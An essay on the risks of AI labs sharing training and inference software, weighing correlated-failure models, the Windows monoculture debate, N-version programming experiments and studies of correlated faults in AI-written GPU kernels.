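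Few faults will meet all five conditions. If a fault had a 70% chance of meeting each condition, given that it met the earlier ones, about 17% of faults would meet all five. But large projects fix hundreds of faults a year, so even a small share could matter. Of the documented cases, the DeepSpeed fault comes closest to meeting all five. It probably weakened the baselines of several research papers at once, but it is not known to have affected any flagship model.

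### An illustrative model of ten labs

Suppose ten labs each write their own software, and each lab has a 10% chance per year of a serious fault that affects its models. Or suppose they all share software that has only a 4% chance per year of such a fault because more people test it. These figures are invented to show the trade-off.

| | Separate code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular lab is affected | 10% | 4% |
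| Expected number of labs affected | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% |
| Expected harm, if harm is proportional to the number affected | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm, if harm grows with the square of the number | 1.9 | 4 |

Let X be the number of labs affected. The average of X² equals the variance of X plus the square of its average. For separate code, the average of X² is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 1² = 1.9. For shared code, X is either 0 or 10, so the average of X² is 0.04 × 100 = 4.

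With the 4% chance of a fault assumed here, shared code is better if harm is proportional to the number of labs affected, and it would stay better at any chance below 10%. If harm grows with the square of that number, shared code is better only if its chance of a fault is below 1.9%. At 4%, the two arrangements are about equal when harm grows with the 1.5th power. Two people could therefore agree about every documented bug and still disagree about sharing, because they differ on how reliable shared code is or how steeply harm rises. Nobody has measured either for AI labs.

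The result also changes a great deal with assumptions about overlap:

| Arrangement | Expected harm, growing with the square |
|---|---|
| Separate code, independent faults | 1.9 |
| Separate code, plus a 1% chance of one mistake that affects all ten labs | 2.9 |
| Shared code, and every lab triggers the fault | 4 |
| Shared code, and each lab independently has a 50% chance of triggering it | 1.1 |
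| Two shared programs with five labs each, each with a 4% chance of a fault | 2.1 |

Shared code can be safer even when harm grows with the square of the number of labs affected, because a fault may be triggered by some labs' settings and not others. The expected harm of 1.1 is calculated for labs whose settings are unrelated. If the settings were so similar that either all ten labs triggered the fault or none did, the expected harm would be 2, slightly more than with separate code.

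Dividing the labs between two shared programs cuts the expected harm roughly in half. Two programs remain better than one as long as each has less than about a 7.5% chance of a fault. vLLM and SGLang provide some of this benefit, but not for faults in FlashInfer, which both use.

The model leaves out how long faults last, how large the labs are and how severe each fault is. It also treats the chance of a fault as fixed. Attackers have more to gain from a program that more people use, so for deliberate attacks the 4% could rise as more labs adopt the code.

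### The dispute over Windows

Security specialists had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in 2003. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, pointed out that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They called this a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. Computer worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same weakness. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power, published the paper.

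Redundancy and diversification protect AI software against different kinds of failure. Redundancy means keeping spare copies of a system, which protects against random breakdowns but not against a flaw that every copy has. Protecting against a shared flaw requires diversification, which means using different kinds of system. A lab uses redundancy when it reruns a calculation on a second chip, and diversification when it checks the calculation with separately written code.

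Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied in *Monoculture*, a pair of short articles in which Geer also restated his case. Aucsmith argued that diversity costs money and adds complexity. An airline, he pointed out, standardises its aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. It does not buy many types in case a design defect grounds one of them.

One of the 2003 paper's own authors later accepted much of this criticism. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the original argument:

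- Computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion that it could have reached.
- Diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have secured is safer than two that less expert staff have set up.
- Two systems are little better than one. They can even be worse, since an attacker can enter a network through whichever is weaker.

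An attacker can get in through the weaker engine when a single lab runs two. But if ten labs run different engines, breaking into one lab's engine doesn't give the attacker access to the others.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended a compromise in which everyone runs the same program but a tool automatically makes each copy slightly different. For example, the tool can rearrange the program's memory so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. This keeps most of the savings from standardisation. But it can't prevent a wrong loss calculation, because the altered copies still have to compute the same thing.

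The comparison with Windows fits security flaws in AI software better than accidental bugs, because a worm uses each infected computer to attack others, while a wrong gradient in one lab doesn't spread to another. The nearest equivalent to a worm is the theft of developers' publishing passwords, which attackers have used to tamper with one package after another.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

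The ten-lab model gives a tiny chance of total failure because it assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed N-version programming, which runs several versions of a critical program side by side and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions rarely make the same mistake.

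Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, used Pascal and did not communicate. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and those that passed then ran on the same million inputs. Given how often each version failed, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. The actual number was 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

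*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the versions as individually extremely reliable. They failed together because some inputs were hard for everyone, especially those that required awkward geometry.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each program fails on a tenth of those, while no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Independence would predict that two given programs fail together on one input in a million. In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often. In general, if θ is the chance that a program fails on a particular input, two programs fail together with probability

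average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment did have limits, since the programmers were students and the common specification may have caused some of the common mistakes. But AI labs have the same problem with common specifications, because they implement formulas from the same papers. The loss-averaging mistake occurred in several projects' own code.

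Separate code therefore gives less protection than the figure of 10⁻¹⁰ suggests. Even a 1% chance of a shared mistake makes it a hundred million times more likely that all ten labs fail. Butler and Finelli add in their NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. But separate code still gives some protection. The 1,255 joint failures occurred on only about 0.13% of the inputs, while programs that share all their code would all fail whenever one did.

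### Shared components and shared outcomes

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that decisions can get worse overall when many organisations use the same algorithm to make them, even if the algorithm is better than each organisation's own judgement and never breaks down.

Suppose two firms hire one after the other from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the applicant ranked second. If each firm makes its own ranking, the second gets its top-ranked applicant unless the first firm has already hired that person. The independent rankings may be less accurate, but the second firm benefits from a separate assessment. Under some conditions this benefit outweighs the loss of accuracy, although each firm would still do better by switching to the shared ranking.

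The ten-lab model has a similar conflict between individual and collective interests. Each lab reduces its own risk from 10% to 4% by moving to shared code, but if harm grows with the square of the number of labs affected at once, the total expected harm rises from 1.9 to 4. No lab has a reason of its own to maintain different code, even though that diversity would reduce the total harm.

The hiring result doesn't carry over to kernels. Two labs that multiply the same matrices should get the same answer, apart from rounding, so a second answer has no value when the first is correct. The result is more relevant to design choices such as the type of attention, where labs collectively learn more by trying different options. The size of the effect is also disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) set an upper limit on the losses in one kind of hiring market and concluded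 that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk there.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied a case closer to shared software. They asked whether systems that share components, such as training data, tend to fail the same people. They measured how often every system fails the same person, then divided that rate by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, 4% of applicants should be wrongly rejected by both. If 10% are, the ratio is 2.5.

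Sharing training data reliably increased this ratio. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how each developer adapted it. Training software influences a model's answers less directly than data does, so sharing it could have an even weaker effect. If two labs had the same optimizer fault but different data, both might get worse models that fail on different questions. No public study appears to have measured the effect of sharing training software.

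### What developers gain from sharing

Most developers could not write this software alone. PyTorch is the work of hundreds of people, and a university group could not build its own framework of similar quality. The 10% in the ten-lab model might be plausible for a rich company but is probably far too low for a small team. Sharing is therefore much easier to justify for small developers than for the few labs that could afford to build their own software.

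Developers also need only a limited set of operations, so thorough testing of a few shared kernels benefits many models. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of kernels built from 47 model designs that could run 472 of the 499 designs in Hugging Face's Transformers library without any added operations. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) analysed 1,303 records of real use from four serving systems and found that one attention operation took 36% of the chip time spent on the 30 operations studied, while the top five took about 64%. A fault in one of these heavily used kernels could therefore affect a great deal of work, but maintainers also know which kernels to check first.

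Shared software can also spread a repair to many users quickly, as it did with truncated importance weighting. The slow repair of the loss-averaging mistake partly supports more sharing, because no single fix could reach every project.

Public code also makes results easier to check. Outsiders could trace the weak baselines in the papers on mixed-policy training to DeepSpeed because its code was available to read and run. If a company had made the same mistake in private code, readers would have seen only a plausible score.

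### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems are making it much easier for labs to write their own code. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta whose AI-written kernels already run in production, including on Meta's own chips. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to produce a mixture-of-experts kernel that was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. In principle, every lab could have its own kernels, which would make it less exposed to faults in the shared ones.

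Many supposedly new kernels rely on existing code. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, examined two public collections containing 470 AI-written kernels and found that 229 of them called an existing library for core calculations. This isn't always cheating, because the developers who generated the kernels may not have forbidden it, but any fault in the library also affects the kernels that call it.

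*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* found the same habit when six models had to write kernels in an unfamiliar language. Kimi K2.6 solved 23 of the 30 tasks completely, but code in the required language did most of the computation in only 10. None of the six models beat the kernels in production on the typical task, though Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1%. Newer models have since replaced most of the six.

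Kernels that work alone may also fail together. Oliaro and colleagues installed complete sets of AI-written kernels in 11 real models, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were crashes or conflicts with the compiler, which a lab would notice. In a few sets, every kernel passed its individual tests, but the set corrupted the model's output, for example by producing images that showed only texture. After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the serving speed of language models was within 6% of their speed with production kernels, so labs currently have little reason to switch for speed alone.

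The best evidence on whether AI-written programs repeat each other's mistakes comes from a new version of the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in the million main inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The Pascal programs, the closest match to the original experiment, had 419 of these shared failures, compared with about 3 expected.

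Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the one through all three has a radius of about 5. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

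Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three failed on 131. More than half of the programs never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 older models and 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when one model had written all three. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed size. This is a bad sign for kernels, because several of their worst faults appear only at large sizes.

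Neither experiment tested GPU kernels, but kernel tests give some reason to expect the same result. In *EdgeKernelBench* (2026), memory errors caused more than half of the GPU failures of both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which come from different companies. These errors may not be the same mistake, so they are only weak evidence of a shared fault. Weak tests could also miss shared mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) shows that typical AI copying errors can pass tests that use only one fixed size and a few samples. More varied inputs exposed every faulty kernel in its collection.

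AI assistants may also standardise details that nobody thinks to specify. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs from data-science competitions. The programs' wording and small details became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but their general approach did not. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a starting value for random numbers used 42, a joke from a science-fiction novel. Burtch suggests that people choose the method themselves and leave the rest to the assistant. In a kernel, those details could include the choice between 32-bit and 64-bit integers for calculating memory positions, which led to the Mamba overflow.

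Whether AI-written kernels add diversity also depends on where they end up. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) provides a way to insert them into existing engines without rewriting them. If the best kernel is then added to FlashInfer, users of both vLLM and SGLang can get the same kernel and the same faults, as they can with a human-written one.

A lab could gain more by continuing to use the shared kernel and checking it against AI-written ones. An AI-written kernel used only for checking can be slow, which makes it much easier to write. If its output differs from the shared kernel's by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. The experiments suggest using a different company's model from the one that wrote the original. The model should also work from the mathematical definition, because if it translates the existing code, it may copy the mistakes.
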